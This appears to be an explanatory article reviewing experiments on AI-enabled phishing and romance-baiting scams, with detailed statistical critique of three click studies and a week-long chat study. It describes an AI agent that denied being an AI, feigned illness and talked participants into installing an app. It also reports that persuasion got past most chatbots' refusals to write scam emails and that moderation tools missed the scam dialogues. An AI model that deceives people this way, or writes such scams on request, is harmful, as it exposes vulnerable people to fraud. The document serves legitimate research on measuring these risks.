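# Truncated-harm studies of AI-enabled fraud and manipulation

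## What a truncated-harm study is

A truncated-harm study is an experiment in which researchers run a scam or an attempt at manipulation on real people, stop it before anyone loses money, data or health, then tell the participants what happened. The design is older than AI chatbots. In 2015, economists sent fake password-recovery emails to employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Since about 2023, security researchers have run similar tests to find out what large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, add to fraud.

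Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses for 2024, according to FBI figures cited by Heiding and Lermen (2025) in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* But complaints and surveys capture only what victims recognise, remember and admit, as Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, whereas an experiment records what people do when the scam arrives.

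Researchers have no agreed name for the design. Yu and colleagues, who had a fictitious government agency contact 644 older people around Chicago, call theirs a "behavioral experiment". Heiding and Lermen call theirs a "human validation study". In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), the economists at the Dutch ministry, use "field experiment", a term that also covers much research without deceit. "Truncated-harm study" describes what the three have in common: a harmful process, real targets, a deliberate halt and an explanation.

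Some research on AI-written scams falls outside the definition because nobody in it faces an attack. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants supplied details about themselves and then judged how convincing the resulting scam messages were, knowing that the messages were fictional and written by an AI. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also collected ratings, on the grounds that testing such emails on the people they target "raises substantial ethical concerns".

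### A phishing test from recruitment to debriefing

Phishing means sending messages that pose as legitimate to get the recipient to open a link, give up data or pay. Generic phishing uses the same text for many people, while spear phishing tailors the text to one recipient. Suppose a university team wants to know whether people open more links when a language model tailors the text.

The team recruits volunteers with campus flyers and a small gift card, and gives them a cover story, an account of the study that leaves out its real purpose. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) told volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails", because the word "phishing" would have put them on guard, and did not mention that clicks would be tracked. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*,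 a University of Florida study of deception and ageing, researchers told participants that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others". A team can also seek authorised deception, in which participants agree that the researchers may mislead them, without learning how.

Participants do not always volunteer. The Dutch employees learned only afterwards that they had taken part in an experiment. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran their test during compulsory security training for staff at a German university. The university announced the training a week ahead.

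The team then randomly assigns participants to receive a generic or a tailored email, and has to get both past the spam filter. Czybik and colleagues had their server exempted from filtering. Heiding and colleagues based their generic email on spam from their own inboxes, found that many email programs blocked it, and toned it down until every program they tested let it through (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, preprint). A criminal would have to get past the filter without an exemption, and the toned-down email is probably a better scam than the spam it came from.

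Each email contains a tracked link unique to its recipient, so the server can log who clicked and when. In the imagined test, the researchers stop the process at the click. They don't install software or request a password, and the person who clicked sees a landing page. Czybik and colleagues used theirs to explain that the email was a harmless exercise and to teach people how to spot the next one. Heiding and colleagues redirected people to a survey asking why they had clicked and, about a week later, asked everyone else the same questions.

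The study ends with a debriefing, in which the team tells all participants, including those who never clicked, what it did, why, and what they can do about their data. The timing varies widely. Baillon and colleagues debriefed the whole ministry the day after the final email. Yu and colleagues made their calls in late 2021 and planned a discussion with participants and a talk on fraud. The pandemic interrupted their debriefing, which was still under way when they published in September 2023.

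### The steps of a fraud

A phishing test covers only the opening of most frauds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the rest. It covers romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. It draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom were survivors of trafficking.

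The scam has three stages. In the "Hook", workers send out masses of "wrong number" texts and dating-profile messages, find out each target's job, family and investment experience, and drop the unpromising ones. In the "Line", they write to the target daily for weeks or months, posing as someone attractive and self-made, and gradually introduce investment advice. In the "Sinker", senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform, where early gains appear and small withdrawals often succeed, then press for larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers invent fees, freeze the account or report an error, each as a pretext for extracting more.

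Across different kinds of fraud the sequence comes to about six steps. Researchers have halted the process at several of them.

| Step | What happens | Where researchers have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A message, letter or call reaches the target | Too early to observe any response |
| Reply or click | The target answers or opens a link | Heiding and colleagues; Heiding and Lermen; Czybik and colleagues |
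| Trust | The target comes to rely on the sender and acts on requests | Gressel and colleagues: installing a harmless app |
| Disclosure of data | The target hands over a password or identity number | Baillon and colleagues: a password; Yu and colleagues: part of a Social Security number |
| Payment | The target sends money | Only small stakes in laboratory experiments |
| Failed recovery | The target tries to get the money back and cannot | None of these studies |

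Not every fraud takes the steps in this order, and a password scam may need no trust beyond a plausible logo. People also drop out along the way. Among the Dutch employees who had received no training, about a third clicked and 22% gave a password, so roughly a third of those who clicked went no further. A payment can also fail after the victim has decided to make it. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study told them that he had recently fallen for a real scam and kept his money only because his bank declined the transaction. Heiding and Lermen describe 11% of their volunteers as "compromised", meaning that these people opened a link.

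### Why researchers stop early

The most informative experiment would let the fraud run to the end and count the losses. Research on people needs a review board's approval before it starts, and no board could be expected to approve this. Victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Gressel and colleagues also describe severe emotional harm. Researchers could refund the money, but participants would still have spent weeks attached to someone who did not exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from Google DeepMind, treats it as settled that inducing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible. It cites the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of principles for such research.

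The same caution applies to data. Baillon and colleagues did not record what employees typed into their fake website. A list of working passwords would endanger the ministry no matter who held it.

Researchers therefore rely on a proxy outcome, which they can measure at the stopping point in place of the real harm. A click stands in for a stolen account, or a harmless app for a fraudulent trading platform. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how far AI helps people do harm. They accept that such safe substitutes are necessary but warn that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real settings.

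### Uplift and baseline, with an example

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations apply the word to any gain in human performance from AI, others only to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates uplift by subtracting the risk without an AI assistant from the risk with it, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with AI by performance without it.

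Suppose the imagined team sends 200 generic emails and 200 tailored by a language model. Ten recipients click the link in the generic email and 30 click the one in the tailored email, so the click rates are 5% and 15%. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 3.

That result depends on the baseline, the condition the team compares the AI with. If a skilled human had written the other 200 emails and 28 people had clicked, the same AI emails would show an uplift of one percentage point. Both figures would be correct, but the first applies to a criminal who used to send bulk spam and the second to one who already had an expert's help. Vaccaro and colleagues would give the unaided person a search engine and other ordinary tools, so that the comparison does not overstate the AI's effect.

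The click rate also depends on whether the denominator is emails sent or emails delivered. If 50 of the 200 tailored emails had bounced, the 30 clicks would be 15% of emails sent but 20% of emails delivered. The two are easy to mix up. Czybik and colleagues state that they count delivered messages, yet their 10.0% for AI-tailored emails is 330 clicks out of 3,310 sent. Using the 3,177 delivered, the rate would be 10.4%.

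Using clicks as a proxy for losses adds another uncertainty, because the share of clickers who would go on to lose money may differ between the two emails. Suppose two of the ten people who clicked on the generic email would have lost money, and three of the 30 who clicked on the tailored one. The share of recipients losing money would then rise from 1% to 1.5%, a ratio of 1.5, compared with a ratio of 3 for clicks. If one clicker in five would have lost money in both groups, the ratio for losses would also be 3. Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases if the test ends at the click.

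External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study, for other people, settings and AI systems. If the imagined test were run at a company whose filter stops half of all such emails, the click rates might fall from 5% and 15% to 2.5% and 7.5%. The difference would halve while the ratio stayed the same, so even a sound result can hold in a new setting as a ratio but not as a difference.

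### Fraud and manipulation

Fraud is taking money or data by deceit. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the target can weigh and reject. Most scams involve manipulation, but manipulation does not always lead to a crime. For example, a chatbot could frighten someone into buying a legal supplement.

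Stopping a fraud before payment prevents the loss. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation also does "process harm", because it disrespects a person's reasoning whether or not anything bad follows. On their account, this harm has already happened by the time researchers stop the conversation. They therefore measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy is how far people's beliefs or actions change, including when good arguments rather than manipulation changed their minds.

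AI can also be either a criminal's tool, writing the email or translating the love letter, or the persuader itself, in conversation with the target. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT as a tool, routinely to polish, translate and draft messages. The natural comparison for a tool is the same criminal working without it. Akbulut and colleagues study only AI as the persuader, and their baseline is a set of static information cards with no persuader. Gressel and colleagues' experiment lies between the two cases, since their AI agent ran a week of chats by itself but followed a scammer's playbook. They compared it with human operators doing the same job.

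Researchers take five positions on how best to measure what AI adds to fraud and manipulation. Some send simulated scams to real people, because a person who expects a test does not behave like a victim. Others simulate whole relationships, because they think the costliest frauds depend on trust that a single email cannot build. A third group runs laboratory experiments with small stakes, which allow tight control and thousands of participants. Critics of those experiments would rather directly measure what criminals do with AI and how much money victims lose. A fifth group thinks researchers should not deceive people for this purpose at all.

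## The case for sending people simulated scam emails

Fred Heiding, a security researcher at Harvard, has sent AI-written scam emails to volunteers in three experiments since 2023, two of them with Simon Lermen, an independent researcher. Heiding and his colleagues reason that people open an inbox to get through their messages, and a scam succeeds when it passes for an ordinary one, so a test has to catch people in the same frame of mind. They cite earlier work by their teammate Arun Vishwanath on how much more attentive people become once they are asked whether an email looks suspicious.

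On this view, asking people how convincing they find a scam measures the wrong thing. Even if they answer honestly, they may not know what they would do or, afterwards, why they did it. The retired physician in Heiding and Lermen's study clicked on an email about a discount programme for older people. According to *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters' account of the study, he could not explain why, and said "I don't really need a discount". If a survey had asked him beforehand whether such an offer would tempt him, he would probably have said no.

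Showing that AI can write a good scam is also not enough. Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 project in which Julian Hazell had language models write tailored emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, for a few cents each, and sent none of them. In later projects, researchers had spam filters and human raters score the emails. Such work establishes that AI makes tailored scams cheap, but researchers can only learn whether people would fall for them by testing them on recipients.

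Researchers can randomly assign which email each person receives. The groups should then differ only in the email, apart from luck, so a difference in click rates measures the email's effect. Researchers can also repeat the test as models improve. Those who run these tests believe their errors mostly lead them to underestimate how often real victims would click, because people who have signed up for a study, or whose employer has announced a phishing exercise, are probably more careful than usual.

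Most of the evidence for this case comes from three experiments in which people clicked on AI-written scams. Each experiment has a flaw in its design or arithmetic that limits how much of the clicking we can attribute to AI.

### Four kinds of email for 101 recruits

Heiding and colleagues posted their spear-phishing study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2026. They used a spreadsheet's randomise function to divide 101 recruits from university circles into four groups, and sent each person one email.

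The control group received an adapted spam email inviting them to a research workshop for $320. The researchers wrote the human-expert group's email using established rules of persuasion. It offered research-assistant posts on interdisciplinary projects. For the AI group, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write that person's email. Another group received AI emails that two researchers had checked and could correct. They changed the text of 48% of these emails, usually by one or a few words, and corrected the background research for 8%.

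| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (one email for all) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts (one email for all) | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| AI alone (individual emails) | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help (individual emails) | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

Each click rate is a percentage of emails sent, and the number of people in each group can be calculated from the published percentages. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true click rates that would fit the result. With about 25 people in a group, the interval spans 25 percentage points for the control email and more than 35 for each of the others.

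The AI emails clearly beat the control email. Their click rate was 42 percentage points higher, and even the low end of the interval for that gap is about 17 points. The ratio of the click rates is much less certain. In groups of equal size, the AI emails got 14 clicks and the control email got 3, which makes the AI emails 4.7 times as effective. One more click in the control group would have cut that to 3.5, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14.

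Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts, but their sample is too small to show this. The two click rates are almost identical, but the interval for the difference between them extends about 26 percentage points in either direction, so the AI could be far worse than the experts or far better. With 25 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 40 points or more. The researchers chose the sample size expecting a large effect, which suits a comparison between a good scam and a poor one but can't establish that two good ones are equally effective.

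Everyone in the control group also got the same email, as did everyone in the expert group, so the results for these groups describe those two emails, not spam or expert phishing in general. Adding recipients would not fix this, and the intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty.

The control email was also weak for reasons that have little to do with AI. It asked for money, whereas the expert email and the sample AI email offered research work. It opened with a grammatical error, "I hope this email find you well". As printed in Heiding and colleagues' preprint, the control email advertises an eight-week workshop starting on 1 February 2024, while the expert email gives an application deadline of 15 November 2024. If they sent both at about the same time, the control group received an invitation to a workshop that had ended in the spring. They had given the AI tool the current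 date so that it could add believable deadlines.

In 11 of the 24 copies of the expert email, a link that should have covered four words also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 people who received these copies clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large block of linked text attracted attention, or that a human-looking mistake made the email seem genuine, but they add that the difference may be chance. Without the faulty copies, the experts' click rate falls to 38%, 15 points below the AI's, but a group of 13 is too small to show that the AI did better. Only one recipient mentioned the fault afterwards. The result still supports the argument for observing what people do, because awareness training teaches people to treat such errors as a warning sign, yet most people who received the faulty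 copies clicked.

The comparison with experts is also uneven because the AI researched each target, while the experts wrote a single email to suit two dozen academics. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the AI would compare with a human who had researched each target too. The AI also had help that a criminal might lack. Recruits stated their university and field when they signed up, and the researchers entered these details into the search tool, which made it easier to find the right person when a name was common. The researchers judged 88% of the resulting profiles accurate and useful, and 4% described somebody else.

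In the follow-up survey, about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. These answers fit the idea that tailoring works, but the expert email, a job offer aimed at students and researchers, drew as many clicks with much less tailoring. Tailoring was therefore not the only way to get a click rate above 50% with this audience.

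In the preprint, the researchers say the true susceptibility may be higher because only 60 of the 101 recruits showed any activity after signing up. Some recruits probably never saw the email. But the researchers counted recruits as active if they clicked or if they claimed the gift card within a week. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60 would give 73%, which is too high because it excludes anyone who read the email, ignored it and never claimed the card.

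### The 2023 experiment with GPT-4

This was a second attempt. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 112 people recruited at a university. All the emails were based on Starbucks, which had recently opened a café near the campus. The control group received an existing Starbucks scam, and a second group received an email that GPT-4 wrote when asked to offer students a $25 gift card. A third group received an email written using the V-Triad, Vishwanath's rules for making a deceptive message credible, relevant and familiar in the way it works, and a fourth received one written using both the V-Triad and GPT-4.

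Click rates were 19–28% for the control email, 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for the V-Triad and 43–81% for the combination. Emails people wrote using the V-Triad clearly outperformed those GPT-4 wrote alone. Recipients' explanations often contradicted each other, with the same features persuading some people and putting others off. The researchers took this as a reason to tailor emails to the individual in future.

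A year later the AI matched the experts, and in the preprint of the later study Heiding and colleagues extend a straight line through the two results to predict that AI will soon overtake the experts. Language models improved greatly in that year and have improved a great deal since, but the two experiments are a poor measure of how much. For the second experiment, the researchers replaced the coffee voucher with research jobs, recruited new participants and gave the AI a tool for researching its targets. The gap also narrowed partly because the experts' click rate fell, from at least 69% to 54%.

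In a comment on *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the later study, one reader welcomed the evidence but was puzzled that scammers did not seem to be fully exploiting the method. A reply said it was "just a matter of time". An experiment of this kind can show that an attack would work on its participants, but not how many criminals have started using it.

### AI-written emails to 108 older people

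For the study with Reuters, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 unpaid volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen scam emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three of these emails, for a total of 268. Twelve people clicked, each on one email. Heiding and Lermen also tested whether six AI models would refuse to write such messages, and found that simple persuasion overcame most models' safeguards.

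Of the 108 people, 12 (11%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 18%) clicked at least once in up to three attempts. Of the 268 emails sent, 12 (4.5%) drew a click. Both rates include any emails that went to a spam folder or that nobody opened.

The study used only AI-written emails, with no human-written scams as a baseline, so the 11% measures how susceptible the volunteers were to AI-written scams, not the uplift from AI. If human scammers' best emails would also have caught 11% of these people, AI added nothing to their success rate, although it may have saved them work. If human emails would have caught 4%, AI nearly tripled the rate. The data don't favour either possibility.

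For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the millions of test scams its clients had sent to their own employees in the previous year succeeded. That is a share of emails, and the matching figure for the older volunteers is slightly lower, at 4.5%. The 11% figure is not comparable because it isn't a share of emails. Employees of large companies also differ from retired Californians in too many ways for the comparison to show much about AI.

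The results also do not show which chatbot writes the most effective scam emails. Meta's AI got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got 3 from 83, Claude got 1 from 22, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek got none from 33 and 40 respectively. (These add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total.) Zero clicks from 33 emails is consistent with a true click rate of up to about 10%, which is higher than the 8.8% observed for Meta's AI. The five chatbots wrote only nine different messages between them, so each one's click rate depends on very few messages, and a recipient may have responded to the offer of free coffee, for example, rather than to how Meta's AI phrased it. Reuters states that the test was not designed to compare the chatbots, but Heiding and Lermen break the results down by model and describe Meta's as the most successful.

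The two accounts also differ on whether the 11% is likely to be too high or too low. Heiding and Lermen expect it to be too low, because the volunteers knew they were in a study on emails and received several within a few days. Reuters notes that its reporters may have raised the figure by choosing the most persuasive emails. This selection is realistic, since a criminal gang would also choose its best emails, but it means the study measured chatbots together with experienced journalists, who discarded most of what the chatbots wrote. The study therefore shows only that some older people will open links in emails that ordinary chatbots produced.

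### A field experiment with 7,741 university employees

The largest of the three experiments includes a set of baselines, which the Reuters study lacks. Czybik and colleagues tested the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, and presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. They imagined an attacker who starts with only a list of email addresses. For each address, their software ran a web search and downloaded the first five results. One language model extracted what the pages said about the person, another condensed this into a profile, and a third chose a suitable fictitious sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. All the models were openly available and ran on the researchers' own hardware.

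The search found public information on 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The other 3,731 could not receive a tailored email, so the researchers randomly assigned each of them one of two generic emails. A human wrote one, which asked employees to change their password for the university's file-sharing service, and GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited them to take a staff survey.

The researchers first drew 100 people at random from the 4,010 with public information to receive emails that a person had tailored by hand. They sorted the rest by profile length into three groups of about 1,300. In each group, 200 people drawn at random received one of the generic emails. The other 3,310 people across the three groups each received an email tailored by AI.

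Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients when written by AI and 4.1% when written by humans. The rates were 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for hand-tailored ones. Czybik and colleagues summarise this as a 2.74-fold increase through personalisation.

As noted earlier, the 10.0% should be 10.4% to match the other three figures, which count delivered emails. The ratio of 2.74 appears to include the 24 clicks on hand-tailored emails, because it matches the rate for all tailored emails (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic ones (3.9%). For the AI-tailored emails alone, the ratio is 2.6.

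### Comparing people with similar profiles

The larger problem is that the generic emails went mostly to a different group of people. The search had found nothing on about 85% of their recipients, so these people could not have been sent a tailored email. The headline ratio therefore compares different people as well as different emails. The researchers had sent generic emails to 600 people with public information to check for this bias, and the detailed results in their appendix allow a fairer comparison.

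| Public information found | Tailored by AI | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written | Tailored rate divided by combined generic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) | 1.8 |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) | 1.2 |
| All with information | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 1.8 |
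| None | Not sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) | |

All rates in the table are percentages of delivered emails. Among people with public information, AI tailoring raised the click rate to 10.4%, from 5.9% for the two generic emails combined. That is a ratio of 1.8 (95% interval about 1.25 to 2.5), so the effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure. Against the AI-written generic email alone, the ratio is 1.5, which could be due to chance. In the group with little information, the same comparison gives 12.7% against 7.6%, a ratio of 1.7.

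The headline figure is higher because people without public information clicked on the generic emails less often, at 3.6%. Some of them may hardly use their university accounts. They also received 88% of the human-written emails but only 79% of the AI-written ones. Dead addresses cannot explain this gap, since random assignment should have spread them evenly between the two groups.

Even the fairer ratio doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails also differed in subject. The tailored ones were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and the like, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. A generic conference invitation might have done better than either of those generic emails. To separate the effect of tailoring from that of subject, the researchers would have had to send some people an untailored email on the same subject as the tailored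 ones.

Unexpectedly, people with the longest profiles were only half as likely as the others to click on a tailored email, although the AI had more material to work with. Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of the profiles and emails and found that the models tended to reuse facts when they had only a few, but to paraphrase and drift off the subject when they had many. When the emails were generic, 5.5% of people with long profiles clicked, the same share as among people with short profiles. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the weakness lay in the tailored emails rather than in greater wariness among people with a large public presence, so a better model might not have the same problem.

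### The hand-written emails

A senior researcher with phishing experience wrote the 100 hand-tailored emails, spending five minutes on each target's web pages and two minutes writing, with the same material and list of senders as the AI. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 drew a click (24%, interval 17% to 34%), more than twice the AI's rate. Because the targets were chosen at random from the same 4,010 people, this is the cleanest comparison between AI and a human expert in any of the three studies.

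That result does not necessarily contradict the tie between AI and experts among the American recruits, because the two teams compared different things. In Heiding and colleagues' study, a leading commercial model tailored its emails while the experts sent everyone the same text. At Braunschweig, both sides tailored their emails, and the AI side consisted of small models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Leading commercial models are generally far larger. Neither experiment compares a leading model with a human who has researched each target, so neither shows whether AI matches a skilled spear phisher. The Braunschweig study also tested only one expert writer, and another might have done better or worse.

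A criminal may care less about matching the expert than about reaching more people. The expert needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails, while the software produced about 4,000 in roughly 50 hours, at around three cents each. The AI-tailored emails drew 330 clicks, compared with 24 for the hand-tailored ones.

### Whether the result is a lower bound

Czybik and colleagues call their click rates a lower bound on what such an attack could achieve, for several reasons. They used small local models, partly because a careful criminal would avoid commercial services that might keep records, and partly because the university required it for privacy. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial with consenting people. They used only five web pages per person and did little to refine their prompts. The university also trains its staff regularly and had announced the exercise. In the Dutch ministry's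 experiment, which the researchers cite, people clicked more often when nobody had warned them.

The exemption from the spam filter works in the opposite direction, but it probably made little difference to the content check. When the researchers tested the university's filter on their attack, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. A real campaign might still fail for other reasons. The researchers note, for example, that the university could have blocked theirs by the senders' names once it recognised the pattern.

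On balance, the argument that 10.4% is an underestimate is persuasive, because a stronger model and an unsuspecting workforce would probably produce more clicks on AI-tailored emails. The argument does not apply to the ratio between clicks on tailored and generic emails, because training and warnings may protect people better against the generic kind. The human-written generic email closely resembled those used in two exercises at the same university in 2024, when 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. This time 4.1% did, and the researchers suggest that staff may have learned to recognise such messages. Employees without that training might click on more emails of both kinds, and if the increase were proportionally larger for generic emails, the experiment would have overstated how much tailoring adds.

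## The case for simulating a whole scam relationship

A test that ends when the target clicks a link misses the weeks of conversation that a romance-baiting scam depends on. Researchers who simulate whole relationships argue that AI could change fraud most during those weeks, because one program can hold hundreds of conversations at once, in many languages, for as long as the scam takes. A click test could show no uplift from a tool that doubled the number of people who went on to invest.

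Single messages from such a scam also look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which screen text for harmful content, on 250 AI-generated dialogues that imitated the first week of a romance-baiting scam. The tools did not correctly identify any of them. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of dialogues imitating tax scams, which are full of threats, but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, and it flagged those because of innocent remarks. The romance-baiting dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so no single message contained much to detect. Researchers who test one message at a time are likely to miss the danger too.

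### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through aid organisations, survivor networks and earlier contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording the interviews.

Survivors sketched the floor plans of one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, and personnel staff confirmed the numbers. In that division, 87% of staff contacted victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the victims' money, managed the operation, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although that figure describes a single division. Other compounds probably divide the work similarly, since 127 of the 145 insiders described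 systematic hand-offs between ranks, but the proportions could differ.

The 87% shows where automation would save the most labour, but automating that work would not necessarily add the most to victims' losses. Insiders said that syndicates leave the final stage to their most skilled people, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work, and Gressel and colleagues expect humans to keep that job. If AI took over all the earlier conversation, losses would rise only to the extent that these skilled staff could handle more victims or that victims reached them more trusting.

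Of the 34 insiders who reported using ChatGPT every day, 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Workers paste in a victim's messages and copy the reply. One, who spoke no English, said "It is all ChatGPT now". Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. Fewer than 35% described trials in which AI wrote the opening greetings or helped one worker chat with several victims at once.

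None of the insiders reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage alone. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police raids on the compounds to change that, so their experiment tests a scam they expect to emerge.

### A week of chat with two partners

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its wider networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study. The 22 who finished the main study were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp.

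Participants had to chat by text only with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, for seven days. One partner was a person recruited at the university. The other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that imitated casual texting and denied being an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic.

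The AI's plan began with small talk and moved on to hobbies, childhood memories and the participant's state of mind. On the fourth day the AI pretended to be ill to gain sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human partner also recommended an app on the last day. Both apps were harmless, and installing one cost the participant nothing, unlike joining a fraudulent trading platform.

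Every participant met both partners, so the researchers could compare each person's response to the AI with their response to the human. Some people trust everybody more than others do, and this comparison cancels those differences out, which makes it more precise than splitting the 22 people into two groups of 11.

At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated both partners on statements adapted from published scales.

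| Measure | What participants rated | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made them feel more positive or less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Whether they felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
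| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

All five differences favoured the AI. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Gressel and colleagues label the effect sizes *r*, a measure of correlation, but the values match the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. On that reading, the 95% interval for overall trust runs from about 0.2 to 1.1, so the AI's advantage could be slight or large.

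The AI did best on questions about warmth. Its lead over the human was less certain on whether the partner would keep promises, which is closer to the trust a fraudster needs from someone about to hand over savings. Participants sent the AI 70–80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Writing more to the AI may have led participants to trust it, or they may have written more to it because they already preferred it.

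### Whether the compliance result could be chance

On the seventh day, 46% of participants installed the app for the AI and 18% for the human. In a group of 22, 18% is four people and 46% is presumably ten, although ten out of 22 is 45.5%. Gressel and colleagues call compliance with the AI "significantly higher", but they don't report a test of the difference. They also don't say in the paper or its appendices how many people complied with both partners. Other researchers can't calculate either result from the released material. According to the *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), the shared code and data reproduce the tests of moderation tools, not the experiment on people.

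The missing count decides whether the result is significant. When the same people face both conditions, the usual test is McNemar's. It sets aside everyone who gave both partners the same answer and looks only at those who installed one app and refused the other. If the two partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have chosen the human's app as the AI's, like a coin toss. Totals of ten and four can arise in five ways:

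| Installed both apps | Only the AI's | Only the human's | Neither | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

With a split of 6 to 0, for example, the p-value is the chance that six coin tosses all land the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is the only significant result in the table, and it holds only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If people's two answers were unrelated, about two participants would have installed both apps, which gives a p-value of 0.11. The true split may be nearer the top of the table, since a person who agrees to one such request is probably more likely to agree to another. More participants installed the AI's app than the human's, but Gressel and colleagues haven't published enough data to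 tell whether the difference is significant.

### Differences between the partners besides AI

Even if the difference is real, it may have a cause other than the AI's skill, because the two partners asked for different things. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Students and graduates may have had more use for the productivity app, or have been more willing to do a favour for a friend of a friend. The researchers could have separated the effect of the app from that of the partner by swapping the apps for half the participants.

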